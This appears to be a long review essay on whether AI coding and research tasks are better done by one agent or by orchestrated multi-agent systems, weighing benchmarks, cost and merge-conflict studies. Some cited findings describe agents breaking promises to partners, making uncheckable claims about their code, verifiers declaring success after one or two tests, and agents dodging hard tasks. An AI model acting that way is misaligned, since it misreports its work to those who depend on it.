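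The web-research result is awkward for Anthropic's case, because research is the task it recommends sub-agents for. But Kim and colleagues found that three newer models scored higher on the same benchmark with an orchestrator and sub-agents. GPT-5.2 went from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3.0 Pro from 36% to 44%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. With 100 questions per test, GPT-5.2's gain could easily be chance, but Gemini 3.0 Flash's is less likely to be.

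Kim and colleagues also calculated that adding agents is unlikely to help once a single agent solves about 45% of tasks. This threshold correctly predicted whether more agents would help or hurt in 15 of 16 model-benchmark combinations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But the statistical term behind it, which links the single agent's score to the number of agents, was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for having only six benchmarks ($p = 0.105$). In the journal version, they call the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. It is at best a reason not to add agents to a task that one agent already does well.

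Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and that an orchestrator limited this to 4.4. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the traces, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. Measured by failed tasks, the multi-agent systems made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as a single agent. A seventeenfold increase in failed tasks would have been impossible, since the single agent already failed 53% of them.

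Agents with an orchestrator less often failed to use a fact or state they had already established. The figure for this error was 8.3% with an orchestrator, compared with 24.1% with independent agents and 15.8% to 25.2% in the baseline. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the orchestrator combining the agents' reports. Handoffs lose information, but an orchestrator reading the reports can also catch what an agent left out.

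It is unclear whether the budgets were equal. The researchers state that all systems had the same reasoning budget, 4,800 tokens per trial on average. Yet the orchestrated systems had about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens with nearly the same success rate, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. The settings also list at most 10 iterations for the single agent, while three sub-agents with three iterations in each of five rounds could have had 45 in total. Extra work may therefore explain part of the gain in financial analysis, and it would make the loss in PlanCraft more striking.

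### Tasks that outgrow one context

Equal-budget tests may favour the single agent because their tasks fit comfortably in one context. Tran and Kiela allowed at most 10,000 thinking tokens and no tools. Kim and colleagues' study averaged 4,800 tokens. Even if tool results added to that, it is small compared with the 200,000 tokens at which Anthropic's harness starts to truncate. Anchan and Sen build a mathematical model around this objection. They argue that the theorems in favour of single agents assume that an agent's accuracy does not fall as its context fills up.

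In their model, a long context has an "attention tax", the extra errors an agent makes as its context grows. Each handoff has a "handoff tax", the errors that come from working with a summary. Suppose a task has $L$ steps and each step adds $k$ tokens. An agent fails a step with probability $\varepsilon$, and Anchan and Sen measure the loss as $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$, so that losses from successive steps add up. Let this loss rise by $\lambda$ for every token of context, let each handoff add a loss of $h$, and let the summary be $s$ tokens long. If a fresh agent takes over after every step, dividing the task becomes better from this length onwards:

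$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{2(h + \lambda s)}{\lambda k} \right\rfloor + 1$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and the minimum is two steps. In Anchan and Sen's illustration, an agent checks a ledger in which each transaction adds 400 tokens, a summary takes 300, and a handoff has roughly a 2% chance of spoiling the result ($h = 0.02$). With $\lambda = 0.000005$, a single agent is better for up to 21 transactions, and a chain of fresh agents is better from 22. If $h$ rises to 0.05, the chain becomes better at 52. If length does no harm ($\lambda = 0$), the single agent is never worse.

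They then tested the model with gpt-oss-20b on program-generated ledgers. The agent had to keep a running balance, and some entries referred to an earlier one by its number without repeating the amount. An agent that took over partway through could get these right only if its predecessor's note included the amount. Anchan and Sen measured the two taxes separately and predicted that agents handling five transactions each would begin to outperform a single agent at 10 transactions. The divided system did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They tested no ledger shorter than 20 transactions, so they did not observe the crossover. The longest ledger took about 40,000 tokens, well short of the model's context window.

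Similar evidence comes from a larger model. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues, who used a task with many investors' transactions set among long price tables. Experts designed a system with a separate agent for each investor and ordinary code to coordinate them. GPT-5 scored 96.5 with this system, against 57.0 when it answered repeatedly and took the most common result. The system cost only 16% more, so extra spending probably doesn't explain the gain. Automatically designed multi-agent systems gained at most 6.6 points on the same task, at two to five times the cost. In the expert-designed system, people had decided what each agent needed to see, whereas an orchestrator usually has to determine this itself.

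Isolation can also save tokens, because an agent rereads its whole context at every step. In *RobotUse* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026), an orchestrator gave a robot arm's subgoals to a sub-agent, which chose where to grip from camera images, corrected failed attempts and reported the outcome with its cause. With the same model and tools, the system succeeded in 54 of 120 trials with sub-agents and 49 without, a difference that could be chance. But it used only 597,000 tokens with sub-agents, about a fifth of the 2.9 million it used without them. Anthropic's range of three to ten times more tokens is therefore not a general rule, at least when the alternative is one agent that carries a long history of failed attempts.

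The agents in the ledger and robot experiments took turns, so neither experiment tests parallel work. In Anchan and Sen's model, a single agent that clears its context and continues from a note also counts as a divided system. Their result would apply equally to one agent that compacted its context every five transactions, which Yan's design allows. Parallel sub-agents need a further justification, such as the breadth of the search, and are safest on tasks like the board-members question, where one sub-agent's answer does not constrain another's.

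## The case for one agent that writes and others that advise

A few days after the Cognition and Anthropic essays appeared, Chase (2025) argued in *How and when to build multi-agent systems* that the two largely agreed. Chase's company, LangChain, makes software for building agents.

Chase separates tasks in which agents mainly read from tasks in which they mainly write. Reading is fairly easy to do in parallel, but writing in parallel requires giving each agent enough context to make suitable choices and then merging the results. Conflicting search results also do less harm than incompatible pieces of code. Anthropic's Research system fits this distinction, since its sub-agents only gather information and a single agent writes the report.

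Sub-agents that only read can still go wrong. Chase quotes Anthropic's account of sub-agents that were told little more than to research the semiconductor shortage. One looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. The findings may have had a gap, but the lead agent had no changes to undo.

According to Yan, most multi-agent systems in April 2026 still used sub-agents only for reading, which was closer to a tool call than to collaboration. Yan's *Multi-Agents* describes how Cognition tried to get more out of extra agents while letting only one write.

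### A reviewer with no shared context

Devin Review is an agent that checks pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes. It finds an average of two bugs in each pull request written by Devin, the same company's coding agent. About 58% of those bugs are severe, such as logic errors or security holes. The two agents now go back and forth before a human opens the pull request, sometimes for several rounds that each turn up new bugs.

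Cognition found that a reviewing agent works best when it starts with none of the coding agent's context. Yan gives two main reasons. A reviewer without the specification has to work backwards from the code, so it can question things the coder took for granted, including a user's mistaken request for an insecure design. The reviewer also reads only the changes and whatever it looks up, while the coder's context may hold hours of commands and abandoned approaches. Yan thinks the shorter context makes the reviewer better at noticing subtle faults.

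Yan gives no bug counts for reviewers that shared the coder's context, so the size of the advantage from not sharing it is unknown, as is how much each explanation contributes. A test could give some reviewers a few hundred tokens explaining the coder's reasoning. If they missed more bugs than the other reviewers, context length would be an unlikely cause. Yan's figures also leave out false alarms.

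Even so, the finding is awkward for Yan's own advice of June 2025 to share full traces. It also shows the limits of the theorem that Tran and Kiela used, by which an ideal reader never loses from having more context. A reviewer is useful only for the bugs that the coder left in, so its value depends on how often it misses those in particular:

$$P(\text{bug survives}) = P(\text{coder leaves it}) \times P(\text{reviewer misses it} \mid \text{coder left it})$$

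The coder's trace can raise or lower the last term. It may contain a fact that exposes the bug, but it may also contain the plausible argument that led the coder to miss the bug, and a reviewer that accepts that argument will miss it too.

In the invented payment example, a reviewer with a clean context would see code that can send a payment request three times without an identifier, which looks dangerous given general knowledge of payments. If the reviewer also read the sub-agent's trace, it would take in 60,000 tokens about credentials, rounding and timeouts, and resending the request would then seem like the natural fix. When the evidence of a fault is in the code, as it is here, the reviewer's independence matters more than the extra information. But correctness sometimes depends on something outside the code. If the user had asked for an unusual rounding rule to match an old accounting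 system, the same reviewer would report the rule as a bug.

Cognition leaves that judgement to the coder, which compares each reported bug with the user's instructions and rejects those that conflict with them or fall outside the task. Without this step, the two agents can get stuck in a loop or undo something the user wanted. Yan writes that current models make these decisions reasonably well with some dedicated prompting. But this arrangement lets the coder overrule the reviewer. In the payment example, the coder is a sub-agent that never read about the double charges, so the orchestrator would be a better judge of the warning.

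Cursor's experiments suggest that a reviewer with a worker's full transcript can still add something. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes giving some reviewers the whole transcript, others only the worker's output, and others only the codebase. Some also ran on different models. Lin reports that none caught everything, but they worked well together because they missed different things. If two reviewers each miss half of all bugs, and what one misses is unrelated to what the other misses, only a quarter of the bugs get past both. The second reviewer adds nothing if both miss the same bugs. Lin gives no detection rates, so the evidence that the reviewers worked well together is a developer's impression.

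### Dividing work by context

Anthropic had started from the case for separate contexts, and its guide of January 2026 reached a similar position. The guide warns against dividing work by role, as in the experiment with separate planners, coders, testers and reviewers. Anthropic compares such handoffs to a game of telephone, in which each retelling loses some of the message. It recommends separate agents only where their contexts can be truly separate:

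- for independent research questions, such as market trends in Asia and in Europe;
- for components with a fixed interface, such as a website's front end and back end once their developers have agreed how the two exchange data;
- for checks that treat the finished work as a black box.

Components that need constant adjustment to each other, such as a feature and its tests, should stay with one agent. This rule is stricter than Chase's. Two sub-agents may both write if the interface between them already settles the choices that could clash, and a reading task is a poor candidate for delegation if the sub-agent would need most of the main agent's history.

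Anthropic and Cognition seem to disagree about reviewers. Anthropic criticizes dividing work by role because a code reviewer lacks the context of the coder's exploration, but Cognition found it helpful for the reviewer to lack that context. Anthropic does recommend a verifier, a separate agent that only tests finished work, because checking needs little context. In its sample code, the verifier receives the requirements and a list of changed files, and must run the complete test suite. Cognition's reviewer receives no requirements and looks for faults that nobody has listed. In the payment example, the whole suite passes, so a verifier that relied on it would approve the change, while an open-ended reviewer might object.

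Verifiers also stop too early. According to Anthropic, their most serious failure is to run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* adds that a verifier told only to check whether the output is good will approve whatever it receives. Verifiers therefore need explicit criteria. By January 2026, stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.5 could often check a sub-agent's work themselves, so a separate verifier was becoming less necessary.

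### Consulting a stronger model

In October 2025 Cognition released SWE-1.5, a fast coding model somewhat weaker than the best of the time, and gave it a tool for consulting Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cognition called this the "smart friend". SWE-1.5 did the work and decided when to ask for help. Cognition shared the agent's full context with the adviser, because an adviser needs to know what the agent has already tried.

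A weak model that selects the relevant context for a stronger one may omit the detail that matters, so Cognition gave the stronger model a forked copy of the weaker model's context. It also had the weaker model ask a broad question, such as what to do next, because a narrow question can rest on the wrong diagnosis. If the weaker model had never opened an important file, the stronger model tended to speculate about what the file contained. Yan found it better for the stronger model to tell the weaker one to read the file and ask again, and to raise problems that the weaker one had not asked about.

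The arrangement still did not work well with SWE-1.5, which was too poor at judging when to ask for help and what to ask. A fork gives the stronger model information, but only after the weaker one recognises that it is in trouble. Cognition could require at least one consultation per task, or one for every merge conflict (where two sets of changes to the same code do not fit together), but such rules cover only the difficulties a developer can foresee. Its next model, SWE-1.6, did better, though not yet well enough for Yan. Pairing two strong models, one from the Claude family and one from GPT, brought real gains on the hardest problems. The choice between them depended mostly on which was better at a particular job, such as debugging. Yan reports no scores for any of these pairs.

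Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) does give scores for a similar tool. Claude Sonnet or Haiku does the work and can consult the larger Opus, which usually answers in 400 to 700 tokens. The smaller model makes an empty call and Anthropic's software sends Opus the full transcript, so the smaller model doesn't have to write a brief. On BrowseComp, the web-research test, Haiku's score rose from 19.7% to 41.2% with an adviser. That was still 29% below the score of Sonnet, a stronger model, working alone, although each task cost 85% less than with Sonnet.

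Sonnet gained less, improving by 2.7 percentage points on a set of programming problems in nine languages, while costs fell by 11.9%. Besides the adviser, the two runs differed in that Sonnet used extended thinking only when it worked alone, and Anthropic added a special prompt to the advised run.

By August 2026, Cognition was promoting a reversed arrangement called Devin Fusion, in which the stronger model plans and reviews while a cheaper one carries out the work. Cognition's *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It’s Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026) gives Fusion a score of 63.2 on the company's coding benchmark at $1.43 per task, against 63.6 at $2.68 for Claude Fable 5.1 alone. Because the stronger model is in charge, the weaker one doesn't have to recognise its own limits. The arrangement also brings back the division of labour behind the error-prone edit apply models of 2024, but the cheaper model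 in Fusion is a full agent. ZenML's *Multi-Model Routing for Cost-Efficient AI Code Generation* describes it as having its own tools and gathering its own context, so it can look up what its instructions leave out.

### Managers and child agents

A reviewer or adviser helps when one agent can do all the writing. For larger projects, Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) introduced a manager that splits up a task and starts child Devins, each on its own virtual machine. The manager can correct them midway and read their full trajectories, so they are less isolated than sub-agents that return only a final report.

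Yan reports three faults that took dedicated work to fix:

- Managers gave instructions that were too detailed, a habit from training on small delegated tasks. This did harm when the manager did not know the codebase well.
- Agents assumed that their children shared their information when they did not.
- A child that discovered something relevant to another child's work did not pass it on by default, because training had never required this.

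The first two faults are in the brief, and a longer brief would not necessarily fix either. A manager that has not read the code can write several pages of wrong instructions, and one that assumes its sub-agents already have some information has no reason to write it down. Anthropic describes the third fault when it calls the orchestrator an information bottleneck. One alternative is a shared store where every agent reads and writes findings directly. Anthropic warns that these agents may duplicate work or respond to each other's notes endlessly without getting closer to an answer.

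These child agents write in parallel, which stretches the single-writer rule. Most of the uses Cognition suggests divide naturally, such as having each agent test one page or replace one batch of icons. Yan accepts this kind of parallel work, with a manager that divides it and combines the results. Yan considers swarms of agents that negotiate freely with each other "mostly a distraction".

### How large groups of agents shared their work

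Several developers have nevertheless had many agents write at once. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a February 2026 project at Anthropic in which sixteen agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000.

There was no orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same one, the version-control software forced the second to choose again. The agents had no other way to message each other, but they kept notes on progress and failed approaches in the project's files. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini found that Claude could resolve them.

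Cursor tried a similar scheme in its project to build a web browser but had to abandon the scheme. Lin recounts in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents of equal rank claimed work in one shared file, which they had to lock before changing. They failed to release the locks, and 20 agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Removing the locks ended the waiting, but the agents then avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Carlini's agents locked separate tasks, each often a single failing test, which may explain why such a simple scheme worked there.

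Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the hierarchy that Cursor adopted in place of agents with equal rank. A planner that writes no code divides the project and may appoint planners below it. Workers each take one task, edit their own copy of the code and never communicate with each other. When a worker finishes, it sends its planner a single report of what it did, what it found, any concerns and any departures from the task. Lin first required every change to be free of errors, but then many agents rushed to fix the same small mistake and got in each other's way. The final system tolerated a low, steady rate of errors and wrote more than a million lines of code in about a week.

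In January 2026, Lin reported few conflicts between workers and thought the workers could resolve them on their own. That view changed when Cursor tried to rebuild the database engine SQLite. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours. Workers tended to overwrite the other agent's change or give up their own. Planners had also built the same component without knowing of each other, and the code contained three different SQL packages.

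Cursor's new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. Lin describes several changes:

- Planners make the design decisions themselves and have to ensure that no two branches of the project decide the same question.
- Agents record these decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision contains a link to it.
- A neutral agent resolves merge conflicts.
- An agent that has to break something outside its task leaves a comment with its reasons, which other agents find when their own code stops working.

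OpenAI used far more agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents at once. Agents could send messages only within their own group, but OpenAI later used Codex to collect each group's most useful insights and prompted other groups with them. The agents found the solution 88 hours after the first one started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

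While working on the problem, agents produced about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens. Most of the reasoning therefore stayed in the context of the agent that produced it, even in a system designed for communication.

### Whether a checkable goal explains the successes

Yan objected that the early demonstrations, including the browser and the compiler, had a simple criterion of success that a program could verify. Most real software also depends on taste and on decisions that no test covers. Yan wrote this in April 2026, before the SQLite and Navier–Stokes results, but the objection applies to them too.

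Separate attempts suit the proof best, because Lean either accepts or rejects each one and only one has to succeed. OpenAI even set some groups of agents to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to prove the opposite. Such a contradiction would be a fault in a shared codebase, but it was a sensible way to search for a proof.

The compiler project also had a checkable goal, but that alone was not enough. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each of the 16 agents could work on a different one. Building the Linux kernel was a single task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with the new one. The agents could then trace failures to particular files and work separately again. This method requires a finished,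 trusted version of the product to test against, which few projects have.

The browser had the least precise goal, and people had to supply the judgement for it. Lin kept revising the instructions because agents spent their time on obscure features, neglected speed and used outside code where they should have written their own. The first version's architecture could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the initial specification. Lin later wrote that the result fell far short of polished software.

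SQLite is a harder case for Yan. The agents worked from an 835-page manual and did not know that Cursor would grade them with a large suite of database queries. All four combinations of models eventually passed the whole suite under the new system. But a complete manual leaves agents far fewer decisions to make by their own taste than an ordinary request does. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* mentions another strong case, in which 64 instances of Claude Fable 5 rewrote the programming tool Bun in a new language, producing more than a million lines in 11 days. People use Bun, though a rewrite can take most of its design decisions from the existing program.

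A perfect test score can also hide poor coordination. With Fable 5 as planner, Cursor's old and new systems both passed the full SQLite suite, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. The suite did not measure that difference, which would matter to anyone maintaining the database. Lin compares the two systems but draws no conclusion about whether a single agent would have done better.

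These projects do show that many agents can write one working program together. The new Cursor system succeeded partly because it follows Yan's principle about conflicting decisions. It has hundreds of writers, but each design question is meant to go to one planner. That works for questions a planner can identify in advance. But a worker may decide to repeat a payment request without treating that as a design question, and then neither the planner nor the shared documents would have a record of the choice.

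## Do parallel sub-agents make incompatible decisions?

Yan's Flappy Bird example illustrated how unstated choices can clash when agents work at the same time. Researchers have since tested this on code, where a program can check whether two pieces work together. Parallel agents clashed often on tasks designed to require agreement, but two studies suggest such clashes are much rarer in more ordinary work.

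### Two agents writing one class

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) split the writing of Python classes between two agents. A class combines stored data with methods, which are functions that work on that data. A special method, the constructor, sets up the data, so every other method depends on how the constructor stores it.

The experiment used 51 classes from ClassEval, a public set of programming tasks with tests. In one condition, a single agent running Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the whole class and could see the constructor. In the other, two agents wrote alternate methods without seeing the constructor or each other's code, and a program then joined the methods. To make disagreement likely, Chacón Sartori instructed one agent to store data in lists, which keep items in order, and the other to use dictionaries, which store each item under a key such as a name.

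The specification came in four levels of detail. This table gives the average share of tests that the finished classes passed.

| What the specification contained | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Short descriptions that do not name the data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Only the methods' names and arguments | 55.8% | 24.6% |

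Chacón Sartori concludes that specifications coordinate the agents. The table supports this only in part. Removing detail lowered the single agent's score by about 33 percentage points and the pair's by about the same amount. The gap between them stayed between 30 and 35 points at every level of detail, so even the fullest description did not close it. The pair did lose more in relative terms, since its score fell from about two-thirds of the single agent's to less than half. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the gaps were 26 to 39 points.

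### A list where the other agent expects a dictionary

One of the classes stores students' scores. The code below is a shortened version of what the two agents wrote when they had only the methods' names and arguments.

```python
class AssessmentSystem:
    def __init__(self):                  # list agent's constructor
        self.scores = []

    def get_gpa(self, student_id):       # list agent
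        own = [s["score"] for s in self.scores
               if s["student_id"] == student_id]
        return sum(own) / len(own) if own else 0.0

    def add_course_score(self, student_id, course_id, score):
        # dictionary agent
        self.scores[(student_id, course_id)] = score
```

The last method tries to store a score under a student and a course, but a list accepts only whole numbers as positions, so Python stops with an error. With the dictionary agent's constructor, `self.scores = {}`, the program can save a score, but `get_gpa` fails as soon as there is one to read, because looping over a dictionary yields its keys and the method is written to handle full records. Either data structure would have worked if both agents had used it.

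The joined class passed none of its 31 tests. The clash cannot explain all the failures, because the agents had also changed the methods' arguments. The specification listed a name, a grade and a major for `add_student`, but the list agent wrote a version that took an ID and a name, so the tests for that method would have failed whatever the other agent had done.

### Hidden information or separate decisions?

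In the main experiment, the pair was at a disadvantage both because its agents worked separately and because they could not see the constructor. Chacón Sartori separated these two factors in a further test on 50 classes, in which either both the single agent and the pair saw the constructor or neither did. These are the average pass rates across the four levels of specification.

| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
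|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% |

When the constructor was visible, dividing the work between two agents lowered the score by 15.7 points. Hiding the constructor lowered the single agent's score by 11.2 points and the pair's by 15.3. Chacón Sartori therefore calls coordination the larger cause, though for the pair the two effects are almost equal.

The 15.7 points are also hard to interpret. The two agents had to keep the constructor unchanged, but they still had opposing instructions about lists and dictionaries. No pair was tested without those instructions, so the figure combines their effect with the difficulty of working separately. Two copies of the same model might well choose the same structure without them. The pair also ran at a setting that makes a model's output more varied, while the single agent ran at the most predictable one.

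Another test examined whether a third agent could resolve the conflicts between the pair's drafts. On 53 classes, the pair worked from only names and arguments, and a merging agent then received both drafts. Some merging agents also received the full specification, a report of the conflicts, or both. A program wrote the reports by comparing the drafts and listing conflicts, such as one draft using a list where the other used a dictionary.

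| What the merging agent received besides the drafts | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Only names and arguments | 52.7% |
| Names and arguments, and a conflict report | 52.7% |
| Full specification | 88.9% |
| Full specification and a conflict report | 82.3% |

The conflict report did not help because it showed that two drafts disagreed but not which one was right. In the student example, it made the result worse. The merging agent passed 14 tests without the report and 2 with it.

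The 88.9% is about the same as the 88.3% a single agent achieved by writing the classes from the full specification. An agent with that specification could ignore both drafts and start again, so the test doesn't show that the parallel work contributed anything. The drafts were poor, since they passed no tests when a program simply joined them. The repair also puts every decision back into one context, which is what Yan recommends.

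### Two requests for the same code

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on its ParallACT benchmark, which has 155 tasks in real open-source projects. Each task combines two requests that different users might make of the same code without knowing about each other. The agents were not given opposing preferences.

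In the 85 contradictory tasks, both requests require changes to the same lines. In one example, a function in Ansible, a tool for managing computers, checks whether a name is valid. One user wants stricter rules, and the other wants an option to accept names with dots in them. A single function can meet both requests, but two separate rewrites of it can't simply be merged.

In the 70 complementary tasks, each piece needs something from the other. One task involves a program that identifies network equipment. One agent adds code that recognises a type of switch, and the other adds code that uses that type to name the switch's software, so they have to agree on how to write the type.

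The researchers compared several ways of organising the work. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. Three open-weight models attempted all 155 tasks, each in both Claude Code and Codex. The table gives the average of those six combinations. A task counts as solved only if the final code passes the tests for both requests. When agents worked in parallel, the researchers tried three ways of merging the code and counted the task as solved if any of them worked.

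| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Orchestrator with two sub-agents | 58% | 77% | 46% | 59% |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Parallel, aware of each other | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
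| Parallel, free messaging | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| Parallel, messages at set points | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |
| Parallel, messaging and each other's request | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |

Parallel agents that were unaware of each other did far worse than one agent with both requests, and a lack of coding ability does not explain it. On Opus 4.8's contradictory tasks, one agent's code passed its own tests 68% of the time and the other's 92%. If their changes had always fitted together, and their failures had been unrelated, the pair would have solved about

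$$0.68 \times 0.92 \approx 0.63$$

of the tasks, almost the same as the single agent's 62%. It solved 16%. When the researchers let each agent run the tests for its own request, each passed them 98% of the time, but the merged code passed both sets in only 38% of tasks.

The two kinds of task also failed differently. In 58% of the failures on contradictory tasks, both agents' code passed its own tests but no merge worked. Nearly all of these produced a merge conflict, so the version-control software would have alerted a developer. On complementary tasks, 53% of the failures merged without a conflict and then broke because the agents had chosen different names, arguments or forms of data. Those choices are implicit decisions in Yan's sense, and mismatches between them are harder to notice because they cause errors only when the combined program runs.

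These results support Yan's principle about conflicting decisions, at least for work that overlaps. They do not show how often work overlaps, because Mediratta and colleagues kept a contradictory task only if two separate, correct solutions failed when combined.

### When an orchestrator knows both requests

Results from tests with an orchestrator bear more directly on Yan's argument, because an orchestrator knows both requests, whereas no one does when two agents work for separate users. In ParallACT, the orchestrator had to give one request to each of two sub-agents and could not edit code itself.

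With Opus 4.8, the orchestrator's team scored 4 points below the single agent on contradictory tasks and 9 points below on complementary ones. With so few tasks, these differences could be due to chance. The team used 58% more tokens than the single agent on contradictory tasks and 18% more on complementary ones.

This does not show that an orchestrator can make parallel work compatible. The prompt allowed it to start the sub-agents together or one after the other, and Mediratta and colleagues do not separate the results by the order it chose. If it usually ran them one after the other, its scores of 58% and 77% measure much the same thing as the 54% and 77% from the sequential arrangement. A fair test of parallel sub-agents would have to set the schedule in advance.

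The open models' orchestrators did worse, scoring 14 points below a single agent on contradictory tasks and 13 points below on complementary ones. Yet the same models nearly matched the single agent when two agents took turns without an orchestrator and each received its user's request word for word. The orchestrators' briefs may have left something out, or the orchestrators may have run more of the work in parallel. Their sub-agents may also have done less work. In Codex, these teams' recorded token use was only 26% to 44% of the single agent's, though the count may have missed some of what the sub-agents used.

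Taking turns helped even though the second agent saw only the changed files and its own request, not the first agent's request or reasoning. This weakens the case for Yan's other principle, that agents should share full traces. For these tasks, seeing the code before making its own decisions was mostly enough for the second agent. But each request was self-contained, with no long conversation before it, so a trace would have added less than it might in ordinary use.

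The order in which the agents worked still mattered. The open models solved 60% of contradictory tasks when the agent with the original project's request went first, but 46% when it went second. Giving each agent a second turn nearly doubled the cost on those tasks without improving the result.

### When edit history leads to overwriting

Mediratta and colleagues also let some agents see their predecessor's edit history, a record of which lines had changed. With the history, the share of handoffs in which an agent removed at least half the lines its predecessor had just added rose from 15% to 30%, although the researchers had expected the history to protect the earlier work. Agents that had two turns also restored their own deleted code more often, in 39% of runs with the history and 15% without it.

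The transcripts suggest a reason. An agent that saw another agent's edits in the history often mistook them for a failed attempt at its own request and replaced them. Agents without the history sometimes treated the same lines as existing behaviour and built on them. The history also let agents restore an earlier version with a single command.

The extra overwriting hurt the results less than one might expect. For a single handoff on contradictory tasks, the history lowered the open models' success from 60% to 53%. Opus 4.8's success fell from 54% to 50%, a drop that could be chance. When agents had two turns each, the open models did about three points better with the history in the usual order.

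The history included what the other agent had changed but not the request that explained the change. This shows that adding context can mislead an agent when the rationale is missing. It doesn't directly test Yan's advice, because a full trace would have included the request.

### Whether messages help

In the summer of 2025, Yan doubted that agents could settle conflicts by talking to each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested this on 652 tasks. In each task, two agents each had to add one feature to the same project, and the researchers had checked that the features were compatible. The agents knew about each other and could send messages at any time. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both features. Messaging reduced the number of merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate.

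Agents often left direct questions unanswered or sent information too late to be useful. Some broke promises to leave a piece of code alone or to use an agreed point of connection. Others made claims about their code that their partner could not check because each agent worked on its own copy.

Newer models have become better at discussing shared code and agreeing on what to do, but they still read messages too late. In ParallACT, Opus 4.8 agents discussed the piece of code they shared in 88% of conversations about contradictory tasks and reached a concrete agreement in 59%. For complementary tasks, the figures were 76% and 74%. Agents mostly checked for messages when they started and when they were about to finish, so they left about a third of the messages unread and read less than a quarter before making their first edit.

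On contradictory tasks, 61% of runs in which the agents reached a concrete agreement still ended in a merge conflict. In some, both agents wrote the agreed design but used different variable names or quotation marks, so the software could not merge the two versions. In others, each agent left the merging to its partner. Many of these agents tried to keep their promises, unlike those that Khatua and colleagues had found breaking theirs.

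Overall, messaging improved results slightly but used more tokens. The best version for Opus 4.8 gave each agent an inbox and told it to exchange plans at set points. Agents using it solved 32% of contradictory tasks, compared with 16% for agents unaware of each other, and used 2.2 times as many tokens as a single agent.

Giving each agent the other's full request and telling the two to solve both together helped far more. Opus 4.8 then solved 56% and 83%, close to the single agent's results. In 85% of the conversations about contradictory tasks, the agents decided which of them would write the disputed code. Runs with such a decision succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. The researchers did not assign owners at random, so agents may have found it easier to choose an owner on tasks that were already easier to solve.

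In 15% of these runs, one agent withdrew and the other did all the work, leaving a single writer. On contradictory tasks, the pair used 2.7 times as many tokens as one agent given both requests and did no better. So parallel agents can sometimes resolve their conflicts, but the results on these tasks give no reason to split the requests when one agent could be given both from the start.

### What a useful warning contains

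An orchestrator that foresees a conflict can warn its sub-agents. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) compared a vague warning with an exact plan. In one task from the benchmark, NP-Bench, one agent replaces an invoice's `amount` field, in dollars, with `amountCents`, in whole cents, while another agent writes code that adds up invoices. The agents edit different files, so their changes merge cleanly, but the total is wrong or missing if the second agent used the old field.

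Opus 4.8 failed all 15 runs when the second agent received no warning, and all 15 when that agent learned only that a teammate might be changing something. It succeeded in all 15 when the second agent received the new field's name and unit in advance and the plan merged the first agent's change before the second's. With the same plan, GPT-5-Codex succeeded in all five runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in three of five.

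Complete failure without the plan is unsurprising, because the second agent had no way to learn the new name. The result with the vague warning is more informative, because knowing that a conflict existed did not help an agent that lacked the other side's decision. The same was true of the conflict reports in Chacón Sartori's repair test. Muku changed both the timing and the detail of the warning, so we can't tell from the experiment whether an exact but late warning would have worked.

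*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) provides some evidence that exact information helps even after the other agent has finished. In its tasks, one agent changes a function that another agent relies on. A message describing the completed change rescued 82% of the runs.

For these conflicts, a short, exact message was often enough, without the full traces Yan asks for. But whoever writes the message has to know which decision to describe. Muku listed by hand the files each agent would change and the fields it depended on. An orchestrator would have to work these out itself.

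### A rule that nobody owned

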